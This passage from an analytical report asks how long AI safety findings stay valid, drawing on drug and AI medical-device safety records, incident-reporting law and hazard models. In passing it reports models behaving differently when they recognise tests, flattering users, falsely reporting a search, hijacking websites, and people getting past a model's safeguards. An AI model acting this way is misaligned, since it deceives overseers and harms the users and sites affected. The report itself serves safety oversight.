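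The EU's duty for the most capable general-purpose models is broader than the states' duties. It covers incidents that lead directly or indirectly to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2, 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

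The EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. A 2026 amendment postponed most of these rules to December 2, 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026), so reports are likely to be rare before then. Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the amendment more cosmetic than real and says it mainly gives the EU more time.

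American laws may soon change too. In November, California's government recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These proposals are not yet law, but the governor has signed bills that create a framework for independent safety assessors and a register of AI auditors. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors. If these changes pass, recorded incidents will probably rise, and researchers will have to avoid treating an increase caused by better reporting as evidence that models have become worse.

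### What drug regulators and AI developers can see

Widely used AI models have far more users than most drugs, which makes rare problems easier to find. If a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users each month, a drug with 10,000 users will cause about one case every ten months, while a model with 100 million users will cause 1,000 cases a month. But more cases help only if someone recognises them. Users quickly noticed that GPT-4o flattered them too much, but they would find it much harder to notice that a model was giving slightly worse medical advice than its predecessor.

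AI developers can also see more of how their products are used than drug companies can. A drug company usually hears about a side effect only if someone reports it. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep a record of every conversation and search millions of them, as Anthropic did after the break-in at Hugging Face. Privacy rules and promises to customers limit what it can keep and read. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to run, it has no record of what the model does on other people's computers.

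Outsiders have much less access to records about AI models than about drugs. Insurers, hospitals and national health services hold records that a drug's maker doesn't control, so academics can study the drug without the company's permission. Researchers used British medical records to study rofecoxib in this way. The equivalent records for an AI model belong mostly to its developer. Outside investigators examined the OpenAI models' behaviour, but Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident that the company had not disclosed, in which AI agents hijacked a German website in May.

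Members of the public can report an incident through California's confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But someone who has been harmed may not know which model was responsible, or that a model was involved. Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but the link to OpenAI's models became public only when OpenAI disclosed it.

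How easily a harm can be tied to a product depends on where the harm happens. If a model breaks into a server or falsely reports running a search, its logs may show what it did. The developer can then put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times and count how often it happens again, though the model may detect that the repeat is a test. Doctors can sometimes stop a drug and see whether a symptom fades, but they can't recreate a patient's heart attack to check whether the drug caused it.

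AI developers are less able than drug regulators to detect harm that happens after the event that caused it. Suppose a model wrongly tells someone that chest pain is probably indigestion, and the person has a heart attack the next day. The advice is in the developer's log and the heart attack is in a hospital record, but nobody routinely links the two. The FDA's Sentinel system can match a prescription with a later hospital stay because both appear in the same patient's insurance records. Until something similar exists for AI, developers' counts will mostly cover harms that are visible in the conversation.

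## Which differences between drugs and AI models matter, and in which direction?

About a quarter of newly approved drugs later have a serious safety event, so FDA approval isn't proof of safety. In May 2026, however, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were considering a process for releasing risky AI models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

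Hassett used drug law as a model for regulation, not drug outcomes as a forecast, and evidence for one use isn't evidence for the other. A government could copy the FDA's procedures exactly and still see AI safety findings fail far more often than drug approvals do, while a developer with no regulator might match the drug record.

### The case for the comparison, and two doubts

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, draws on interviews with 20 experts to argue for FDA-style oversight of large general-purpose AI models. It compares these models mainly with the FDA's Class III medical devices, the riskiest of three classes. The institute considers the models at least as complex as the devices, more novel and potentially as dangerous, and concludes that developers should have to show evidence of safety before selling them. Regulators would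 also learn from each review, which is valuable in a field without settled tests.

In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute also values what regulators learn. The drug industry was opaque until the FDA began to demand evidence, which led companies to find out how their products worked. But the institute calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thinks the approach suits specific applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on, because nobody can list all the uses of such models in advance.

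*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed approval scheme based mainly on how the US government certifies aircraft. Large AI developers all go through similar stages, from design and training to testing and release, so a regulator could set a checkpoint at each one. Few firms can afford to train the most capable models, so a small agency could examine each model closely.

All three reports defend a procedure, but they also suggest a reason to take the forecast seriously. In both fields, a company tests a complex product on a limited scale, someone judges the results, and then a much larger and more varied group of people uses the product. If most surprises come from that increase in scale and variety, the drug record should be informative about AI too.

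Daniel Carpenter, who led the research on FDA deadlines, is more doubtful. He and Carson Ezell wrote a 2024 paper on the pitfalls of approval regulation for AI, which *Certified Safe* discusses at length. They object that this kind of regulation suits fields with "large samples and well-defined risks", and that AI is not such a field. The FDA can estimate a new drug's risk to the heart partly from decades of data on other drugs, but AI has no such history.

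Carpenter and Ezell also raise the "Lucretius problem", which is that people who set safety standards tend to assume future harms will be no worse than the worst they have already seen.

*Certified Safe* replies that a regulator might manage without precise estimates, for example by making firms reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This is a fair defence of using drug law as a model, since a regulator can start with little data and learn as it goes. It doesn't help the forecast, because a base rate consists entirely of data about past cases. The forecast requires examining each difference between drugs and AI models, because any of them could change how often findings need revising or how quickly anyone notices, or make the drug figure irrelevant.

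### A product that keeps changing

The AI Now Institute points out that a drug is a fixed object, while many AI systems vary. A pill that the FDA approved in 2005 contained the same molecule in 2015, but a developer can change an AI model's weights, its standing instructions, the tools it can use and the safeguards around it. Any of these changes can invalidate a safety finding. For example, more training may give the model an ability it lacked, and a new tool may let it carry out an attack it could previously only describe.

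A finding can go out of date even when the developer changes nothing. Researchers discovered that they could improve a capable model's answers by prompting it to reason in steps, a technique called chain of thought. *Certified Safe* notes that this suddenly raised estimates of what the best models could do. Tests run without the technique had underestimated the models' abilities.

The pace of change is also very different. In 2024, *Certified Safe* put the gap between generations of leading models at one to two years. OpenAI then went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, about seven months later, with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in between.

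Among drugs in the 2001–2010 cohort that had a safety event, the median time to the first one was 4.2 years. A developer that released a new model every ten weeks would release more than 20 successors in that time.

AI models change often, which makes a safety finding more likely to stop applying to the product people are using. This rarely happens with a drug approval, so the drug rate is probably too low for a single AI finding.

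Frequent change also makes slow harms harder to discover. If a harm takes a year of use to appear, the developer may have replaced the model several times by then, and investigators may be unable to tell which version caused it. Some problems will never be counted, because a developer can fix them in the next release without disclosing them.

A researcher could try to solve this by treating a whole series of models as one case. Some flaws persist across versions. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was still present in GPT-5.4. A series also lasts long enough to compare with a drug. But the safety finding would then have to cover the whole series, and developers usually make claims about one model at a time.

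### One flaw in every copy

A new drug reaches patients one prescription at a time. Doctors can decline to prescribe it and insurers can refuse to pay for it. The AI Now Institute describes these checks as a second line of defence when the regulator has been too lenient. A developer can update an AI model hosted on its own computers without anyone else's agreement, and the update can reach millions of people within days.

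Rapid spread speeds up the discovery of common, visible problems, but it also exposes more people before anyone can react. It doesn't make a finding more or less likely to be wrong.

The other concern is that many people and businesses depend on the same model. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that a failure in one model could have catastrophic effects across all the products that companies build on it. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule too, but patients' bodies differ, so the harm usually appears as scattered cases over months. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so an input that causes a mistake in one copy will probably cause it in the others.

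Suppose 1,000 hospitals use software to check prescriptions, and each product has a 1% chance per year of developing a dangerous fault. The hospitals could each use a different product, with independent faults, or all use the same AI model.

| | 1,000 separate products | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals affected per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that any hospital is affected in a given year | Over 99.9% | 1% |
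| Hospitals affected in a bad year | About 20 | 1,000 |
| Chance of ten years without a fault | Practically zero | About 90% |

The average is the same in both columns. With separate products, faults would occur at some hospitals nearly every year, and regulators could learn from them. Ten years without a fault would be strong evidence that the risk was well below 1%. With a shared model, ten years without a fault would be the most likely outcome even if the risk were 1%, so it would be very weak evidence of a lower risk.

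Shared flaws therefore leave the average failure rate unchanged, but they make that rate slower to learn and the worst year much worse. A base rate from drugs can help estimate only the average.

### Users who look for weaknesses

Attackers deliberately search for an AI model's weak points, which a disease doesn't do to a drug. Bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics, but this mainly makes the drug less useful. In 2024, *Certified Safe* reported that many new attacks on models' safeguards appeared every month, even in the academic literature. Developers such as Anthropic and Google encourage some of this work by paying people who report weaknesses in their systems.

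The closest parallel among drugs to the misuse of AI models is probably the misuse of opioid painkillers. Many boxed warnings concern addiction, so drug regulators have experience with products that people misuse. However, misusing a painkiller mostly endangers the person who takes it, while someone who gets past an AI model's safeguards may endanger people who have never used it.

Attackers make findings about safeguards more likely to turn out wrong. Whether they also bring weaknesses to light depends on who succeeds first, because researchers usually report a weakness and criminals usually keep it secret. The drug rate is no use for these findings. A better reference class would be other security measures, such as copy protection or spam filters, and how long each lasted before someone defeated it.

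Attackers matter much less for ordinary misbehaviour, such as making up facts, because most users aren't trying to cause it. The comparison with drug side effects still makes sense for this kind of problem.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen's software did the same in 11 million diesel vehicles, cutting emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. The company gave regulators false explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them the truth.

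Volkswagen's engineers deliberately made cars behave differently in emissions tests than on the road, whereas a model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Some models behave better in tests and others worse, so the drug rate could be too low or too high for findings from tests that models can recognise.

### Taking a product back

A developer can replace a model on its own computers within days, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. It can also withdraw a model and bring it back. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) describes such a case. After Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, another company claimed to have found a way around Fable's safeguards. The White House then used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic found the rule too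 complex to enforce and shut the models down. Fable returned some weeks later with tighter safeguards, which pass more requests to weaker models.

Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and opposes FDA-style approval of AI. But he thinks the Fable shutdown was in some ways worse, because the public never learned what made Fable too dangerous or what made it safe enough to return. This secrecy also makes safety withdrawals harder to count. The FDA normally publishes its reason when it asks a company to withdraw a drug, but a researcher would have to guess whether Fable was shut down because of a real hazard or for political reasons, which Londoño fears could come to drive such decisions.

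The easier a release is to reverse, the more often it will probably be reversed. When the FDA takes a drug off the market, patients may lose a treatment they need. An AI developer can usually go back to the previous version, so it can act on weaker evidence and for smaller harms. A developer with many rollbacks may just be careful, and its rollbacks shouldn't count as equal to drug withdrawals.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, the developer cannot take the model back. The weights amount to a single computer file, and *Certified Safe* points out that having the file is equivalent to having trained the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that sites such as Hugging Face remove harmful models. This would prevent new downloads from those sites but would not affect copies people already had.

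A drug is easier to recover than an AI model because it exists in a limited quantity that officials can find and seize. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who retrieved the remaining 234 gallons, though more than 100 people had already died.

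After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still issue new warnings about dangers but cannot withdraw the model as a drug can be withdrawn. The drug withdrawal rate of about 4% therefore can't be used to forecast withdrawals of these models.

### Many moderate harms and one catastrophe

A base rate counts events without regard to their size. Suppose a developer publishes 100 safety findings and later revises 25 of them, each after a harm that scores 10 on some scale, for a total of 250. Suppose each finding also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that scores one million. The expected harm from catastrophes is then 100 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 100,000, or 400 times the total for the ordinary harms. Yet there is a 90% chance that none of the findings leads to a catastrophe, so a researcher would probably see only the ordinary revisions.

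The drug record can't be used to estimate the risk of an AI disaster that kills millions of people. None of the 560 products approved from 2001 to 2019 caused a disaster on that scale. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 0.5% per product, which is far too high to be reassuring. The limit also applies only to drugs, which mostly harm the people who take them, while an AI model that helped someone release a new virus could harm everyone else. Relying on past drug harms would be a clear case of the Lucretius problem, the mistake of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

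In some fields, engineers can calculate the risk of a rare disaster before one happens. US rules for commercial space launches, for example, limit the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast to 0.0001. *Certified Safe* argues that it is unreasonable to expect such precision for advanced AI, because people have too little experience of the risks and understand too little about how the models behave. The drug rate measures something different from findings about catastrophic harm, so it is neither too high nor too low as a base rate for them.

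### AI-enabled medical devices as a closer reference class

Medical devices that contain AI have more in common with language models than drugs do. Most of these devices analyse medical images. Radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 the FDA had cleared, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Like language models, many learn from data and can change through software updates. They may also do worse in use than in tests. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review which concluded that even AI programs with strong results before sale "frequently" perform worse in varied clinical settings.

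**Clearance by similarity.** Nearly all these devices reach the market by a route called 510(k). The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale (the predicate), but doesn't have to run a new trial on patients. The predicate may itself have been cleared because it resembled a still older device, so a gap in the evidence can carry over to many later devices. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes "predicate creep", in which successive devices drift from the use the FDA originally approved.

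AI developers risk a similar drift when they report that a new model is about as safe as the last one. If each model misbehaves 10% more often than its predecessor, every comparison looks reassuring, but the fifth successor misbehaves 61% more often than the original (1.1^5 = 1.61). A developer can catch this by also comparing every new model with the same early model.

The clinical evidence for AI medical devices is often limited. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that about half of the devices had a published clinical performance study when the FDA authorised them, and a quarter explicitly had none. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials.

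Device makers can ask the FDA to approve future software changes by submitting a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them and their possible effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. At the end of 2024, the agency finalised guidance meant to simplify the approval of AI devices, according to TechTarget.

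These plans let a device change under its original approval. Anthropic similarly meant its 2025 sabotage risk report to cover later models within a specified scope. An AI developer could go further and list the changes to a model that would require new tests.

### How often do makers recall AI devices?

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 950 AI devices in the FDA's recall database in late November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%), and 109 of these recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew that the department could not confirm the numbers.

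A device recall is often milder than a drug withdrawal. The maker may correct the device, for instance with a software update, while hospitals keep using it.

Lee and colleagues also used survival analysis to estimate how many devices would have at least one recall within a given time.

| Time since clearance | Devices with at least one recall | Chance of a first recall per year in that period |
|---|---|---|
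| 1 year | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 years | 6.5% | About 1.6% |
| 5 years | 8.2% | About 0.9% |

The last column is the number of devices first recalled in each period, divided by the number not yet recalled at its start and by the period's length in years. The risk of a first recall was highest in the first year and fell to about a quarter of that level by the fourth and fifth years.

The researchers also report that 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. This comparison is less convincing because the number of AI devices has grown quickly, so many were too new to have had a late recall.

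Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a lower recall rate in a similar list. Of 903 devices that the FDA authorised up to August 2024, 43 (4.8%) had a recall. The median time to recall was 458 days, or about 15 months. The lists overlap heavily and their closing dates are only three months apart, so the rates probably differ because the two teams matched recalls to devices differently.

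The difference between types of device is the result most relevant to language models. Only 14 of 664 standalone software products (2.1%) had a recall, compared with 29 of 239 products that combine software with hardware (12.1%). Hardware can fail in more ways, which probably explains part of the gap. But a software company can also fix a problem with an ordinary update without calling it a recall. Lee and colleagues say their count leaves out such updates, so standalone software may have more problems than the 2.1% recall rate reflects.

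Both studies link recalls to weak evidence before sale. In the first, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). In the second, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. However, much of that gap disappeared once Ren and colleagues accounted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the difference between them.

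Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that these companies' devices are more widely used, so people have more chances to notice a fault.

Among the 43 recalled devices in the second study, the most common type of reported problem, affecting 12 devices, was that people used the device in ways its maker hadn't expected. Even trained professionals can use a narrow tool in unplanned ways, and this problem is likely to be greater for a general-purpose model that anyone can use.

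### What the device figures add

About 8% of AI devices are recalled within five years, while 14% to 21% of drugs have a serious safety event in that time. The events are too different for this to prove that the devices are safer. Timing is a somewhat fairer comparison. Judging from the table above, half of the devices recalled in the first five years were recalled within roughly a year and a half. The corresponding time for the newer drugs was 1.8 years. Problems with AI devices therefore seem to emerge slightly sooner than problems with drugs, but still far more slowly than developers replace language models.

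The devices are a better reference class than drugs for a narrow claim about a model, such as how accurately it reads a certain kind of document. They are less suitable for broad claims because each device has a limited set of uses, most users are professionals, and few people have a reason to attack it. Most of the devices also belong to a lower risk class than the one the Ada Lovelace Institute had in mind. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* reports more than 878 in Class II, the middle class, by March 2024.

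The likely directions of the differences between drugs and AI models are clearer than their sizes. Nobody has measured how large most of the differences are, so they can't be added up into a single correction to the drug rate.

| Difference from drugs | Effect on how often findings need revision | Effect on speed of discovery | Is the drug figure usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps changing the product | Raises it | Slows it for delayed harms | Yes, but probably too low for a single finding |
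| Use spreads within days | Little effect | Speeds it for common, visible harms | Yes |
| Every copy shares the same flaw | No change on average | Slows it, because long quiet periods are likely | For the average only, not for the worst year |
| Attackers look for weaknesses | Raises it for safeguards | Speeds or slows it, depending on who succeeds first | Not for safeguards |
| The model may recognise a test | Raises it if the model behaves better in tests | Slows it, because repeated tests mislead | Only after someone measures the effect |
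| The developer can easily reverse a release | Raises the number of reversals | Little effect | Yes, if counts separate minor from serious harm |
| Nobody can recall published weights | Little effect | Slows it, because the developer can't see how people use them | Not for withdrawals |
| One failure could be catastrophic | Unknown | Smaller warnings may not come first | No |

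## How can drug rates be turned into an expected lifetime for an AI safety finding?

The drug studies report the share of products affected over long periods, such as 30.8% within ten years, but an AI developer may replace a model after ten weeks. To apply the drug figure to an AI model, we have to convert it to a rate and choose whether that rate is per year, per use or per version.

### A constant hazard

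The simplest model assumes that the hazard rate never changes, so a product that has had no event for ten years is as likely to have one next year as a new product is. If the hazard rate is λ (lambda) per year, the share of products still without an event after t years is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

Downing and colleagues estimated that 69.2% of products had no serious safety event within ten years. If events occur at a constant rate λ, then exp(−10λ) = 0.692, so λ = −ln(0.692)/10, or about 0.037 a year. The chance of an event in the first year is then 1 − exp(−0.037), or 3.6%. The half-life, the time by which half of all products would have had an event, is ln(2)/λ, or nearly 19 years. The 95% interval around the ten-year figure corresponds to a half-life of about 15 to 24 years.

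The older estimate by Lasser and colleagues, 20% over 25 years, gives a λ of about 0.009 a year and a half-life of 78 years. They didn't count safety communications, so their rate should be lower.

At the higher of these rates, a model on the market for ten weeks has a 0.7% chance of a serious safety event. This low figure assumes that the hazard is constant and that the risk depends on the number of weeks on the market.

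### Drug withdrawals come early

The withdrawals in the older study don't fit a constant hazard. Lasser and colleagues estimated that 4% of drugs leave the market for safety reasons within 25 years, and half of the withdrawals they saw came within two years. With a constant hazard, half of the withdrawals would take about 12 years. Matching the observed timing requires a hazard of roughly 1% a year for the first two years and about 0.1% a year after that. These rates are rough because only 16 drugs were withdrawn, but the drop is large enough to matter when estimating a lifetime.

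The wider count of events fits a constant hazard better. Healio reports when the affected products in the study by Downing and colleagues had their first event. The last column below shows what we would expect under a constant hazard if the FDA had approved the products at an even pace.

| Time by which | Observed | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Half of withdrawals had happened (Lasser and colleagues) | 2 years | 12 years |
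| A quarter of affected products had a first event (Downing and colleagues) | 2.5 years | 2.4 years |
| Half of affected products had a first event | 4.2 years | 5 years |
| Three quarters of affected products had a first event | 6 years | 8 years |

The constant-rate model is good enough for a rough estimate of this wider group of events over the first few years, but it badly understates the early risk of withdrawal. The withdrawal rate in the first two years is about six times the 25-year average, and a language model may be on the market for two years or less.

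A falling hazard also means that a drug deserves more trust the longer it stays on the market. Once it has been on sale for two years without being withdrawn, its worst problems have probably been found. The same is true of an AI model only while it stays unchanged, because each new version may bring new problems.

### Counting uses instead of years

Years are a convenient unit for drugs because, at a fairly steady pace, more patients take the drug, slow harms develop, and researchers finish studies. For AI models, these things happen at different rates. A model can have more users in a day than a drug has in a decade, but slow harms still take just as long to develop.

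Suppose a product harms one user in 10,000, a tenth of the people harmed report it, and analysts need ten reports to notice a pattern. All the numbers in this example are made up. The number of uses needed is

10 / (1/10,000 × 1/10) = 1,000,000

A drug with 500,000 new patients a year would reach a million patients in two years, while an AI model with 100 million conversations a day would reach a million conversations in about 14 minutes.

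| Harm rate | Uses needed for ten reports | Drug, 500,000 patients a year | AI model, 100 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 2 years | 14 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 200 years | 1 day |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | 2,000 years | 10 days |

These figures are averages. Reports arrive at random, so in the first row it would take about 1.6 million uses to be 95% sure of having ten. The time needed also depends on the share of harmed users who report the harm. If only one in 10,000 did, the AI model in the first row would need ten days instead of 14 minutes.

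Even then, the figure covers only the time it takes for enough people to be harmed and to report it immediately. It leaves out any delay before the harm appears, the time someone needs to recognise that ten complaints among thousands describe the same problem, and the time analysts need to check that the model caused it. These steps can take far longer than 14 minutes. OpenAI's staff needed about three days to see what was wrong with the GPT-4o update, although millions of people were using it. The gap in Anthropic's filters lasted eleven months, and more users would probably not have shortened it, because users could not see the problem.

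Applying the drug hazard per use instead of per year gives an absurd answer. The imaginary drug would take ten years to reach five million patients, while the AI model would reach five million conversations in 72 minutes. The model would therefore have a 31% chance of a serious safety event in those 72 minutes, and a half-life of just over two hours.

Heavy use only speeds up the discovery of errors that were in a finding from the start. An AI finding can also become wrong later, when the developer changes the model.

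### Counting versions

Let q be the probability that one update makes a finding false. If q is the same for every update, and one update's effect doesn't depend on another's, the chance that the finding survives k updates is

(1 − q)^k

| Updates since the test | Still valid if q = 5% | Still valid if q = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 56% |
| 3 | 86% | 42% |
| 5 | 77% | 24% |
| 10 | 60% | 6% |

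The 5% is invented, but the update from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 gives some support for the 25%. GPT-5.4's rate was more than double GPT-5.2's for 5 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. No rate rose tenfold, so q would have been zero for a claim that allowed for a rise that large. This is one update by one developer, but it shows that q depends on how precise the finding is.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested language models for bias by having them act as venture capital investors and varying only the founder's name and university. Within a year of the first tests in September 2025, the providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the tests. The fourth still had the same name but behaved significantly differently. All the models tested, old and new, gave more money to founders from elite universities, but in the surviving model this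 advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of what it was. A finding that the models favour elite graduates would therefore have remained true through every change, while a finding about how much they favour them would have been out of date within the year.

Findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability are probably among the quickest to become outdated, because developers work hard to make their models more capable, whereas they aren't trying to make them more biased.

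We can now compare the three units. The table assumes a new version every ten weeks.

| What the hazard depends on | Half of findings have failed by | More than 10% have failed by |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time, at the drug rate | 19 years | 2.9 years |
| Use, at the drug rate | 2.3 hours | 21 minutes |
| Versions, q = 5% | 14th update (2.7 years) | 3rd update (30 weeks) |
| Versions, q = 25% | 3rd update (30 weeks) | 1st update (10 weeks) |

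The same drug record gives a half-life of 19 years or 2.3 hours, depending only on the unit. The number of versions is the most sensible of the three units for AI findings, but the drug record contains almost no information about q because drugs rarely change. *The AI Evaluability Gap*, a June 2026 paper, suggests that evidence that would last years in other fields may become obsolete in months or even weeks for AI. That fits the last row, but it is a general argument, not a measured rate.

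*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the age of a test in days, the number and size of later releases, and changes around the model, such as new tools or memory. Despite its title, the paper gives no rate of decay. It examines 40 studies, chosen for variety, that tested AI models. By the time the studies appeared, 35 had tested at least one model family that already had a newer version. Only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Researchers would need many more repeats to measure q.

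Some findings also fail without an update, for example when someone discovers a better way to prompt the model. A developer can allow for this by multiplying the chance that a finding survives the updates by the chance that it survives outside discoveries. If q is 5%, there are five updates in a year, and outside discoveries overturn findings at a rate of 10% a year, the chance that a finding lasts the year is 0.95^5 × exp(−0.1), or 70%.

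### Which updates call for a new test?

Using a single q is a simplification, because some updates are more likely than others to overturn a finding. Suppose a developer makes nine small updates, each with a 1% chance of overturning a finding, and one large update with a 40% chance. The finding has a 55% chance of surviving all ten (0.99^9 × 0.6). If the developer retests after the large update and the test is reliable, the remaining risk falls from 45% to about 9%, all of it from the small updates.

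Developers don't have to repeat every safety test after updating a model. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that developers need to recheck only the parts of an evaluation whose assumptions the update changes. They can often keep the scoring rules and task definitions, but they need new evidence for claims about the model's answers.

| Change | Findings at risk | Sensible response |
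|---|---|---|
| New training that changes the weights | Abilities, behaviour and safeguards | Retest all three |
| New tool or wider permissions | What the model can do, and the harm a mistake can cause | Retest tasks that use the tool |
| More computing power per answer | Abilities | Retest those near a danger threshold |
| New standing instructions | How often the model misbehaves | Replay recent conversations |
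| New or weaker filter | Safeguards | Repeat the attacks, but not tests of the underlying model |
| New attack or prompting method, with no change to the model | Safeguards and abilities | Retest with the new method |
| New colours in the app | None | No test |

A developer should also retest when it can't tell which row an update belongs in. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle.

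A test can also become less informative over time. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI tests, asks authors to state in advance what would make them reconsider a test. Its examples include saturation, when models score so well that the test no longer separates them, and contamination, when the questions were in the models' training data. If either happens, repeating the same test after each update won't show whether the finding still holds.

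### How much weight should the drug record get?

So far, the drug rate has been the only evidence. Once researchers have a proper count of AI releases, they can combine the two, but they shouldn't treat a drug as equal to an AI release. A beta prior lets them give the drug record less weight. It treats earlier evidence as a number of imaginary cases and adds them to the real ones:

estimate = (imaginary revisions + real revisions) / (imaginary cases + real cases)

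Of the 222 drug products, 71 (32%) had a serious safety event. A researcher who gives this record the weight of only five AI releases would enter it as 1.6 revisions in five cases. If, hypothetically, 4 of 10 AI releases then had revisions, the estimate would be (1.6 + 4)/(5 + 10), or 37%. If each drug instead had the same weight as an AI release, the estimate would be (71 + 4)/(222 + 10), or 32%, and the AI releases would barely change it.

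The difference is much larger when the two records disagree, as the second column of results shows.

| Weight of the drug record | 4 revisions in 10 releases | 1 revision in 10 releases | 40 revisions in 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| 5 cases | 37% | 17% | 40% |
| 20 cases | 35% | 25% | 39% |
| 222 cases | 32% | 31% | 34% |

With a weight of five, the drug record steadies the estimate while there are few AI releases and has almost no influence once there are a hundred. At full weight, it outweighs the first ten releases, whatever their results, and makes the estimate look far too certain. In the first column, the 95% range at full weight is about 26% to 38%. The range at a weight of five, about 16% to 62%, better reflects the evidence ten releases can provide.

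Because no formula gives the right weight for the drug record, a researcher could estimate how many AI releases with known outcomes would be as informative as the whole record, then check whether doubling or halving that number changes the conclusion.

Giving the drug rate a low weight reduces the error from a rate that is wrong for AI, but doesn't remove it. If the drug rate is too low because drugs don't change, it will still pull the estimate down. The 32% also built up over a median of 11.7 years, so a researcher who follows AI releases for 90 days and uses 32% as the prior is assuming that 90 days for an AI model correspond to more than a decade for a drug. Measured in calendar time, the drug rate for 90 days is only 0.9%, and using it lowers the estimate from 37% to 27%, a larger change than the choice of weight makes in this example.

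### One product, many findings

The drug rate is the chance that any serious problem appears with a product. People who rely on a specific finding, such as that a model can't help build a novel weapon, instead want to know the chance that this finding is overturned.

Suppose a system card contains 40 findings, and the chance that at least one is overturned is 30.8%. If the findings are equally likely to be overturned and independent of each other, each has a chance of 1 − 0.692^(1/40), or about 0.9%. That chance rises to 30.8% if the findings can only be overturned all together. The real figure is probably in between, because findings share weaknesses. For example, if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its developer could be wrong about several kinds of behaviour at once.

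Even if most models have at least one safety finding that turns out to be wrong, the tests are not necessarily poor. If a model has 40 findings, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 87%. A developer that publishes more findings will also have more to correct.

Unlike a rate per finding, a rate per product also includes surprises that don't overturn any finding, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. The rate per product is more useful for deciding how closely to watch a new release, and the rate per finding is more useful for deciding when to repeat a particular test.

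### Expiry rules that already exist

Several rules and proposals specify how long a safety judgement should last. Many concern a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised, evidence-backed argument that releasing a system in a particular way would be safe enough.

The most detailed rules are in the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer that signs the code has to report why a model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions that would make that explanation invalid. It must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, if the model's abilities, tools or use change materially, if there is a serious incident, or if better testing methods cast doubt on the old results. When the developer changes the model on purpose, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing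 the change.

For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

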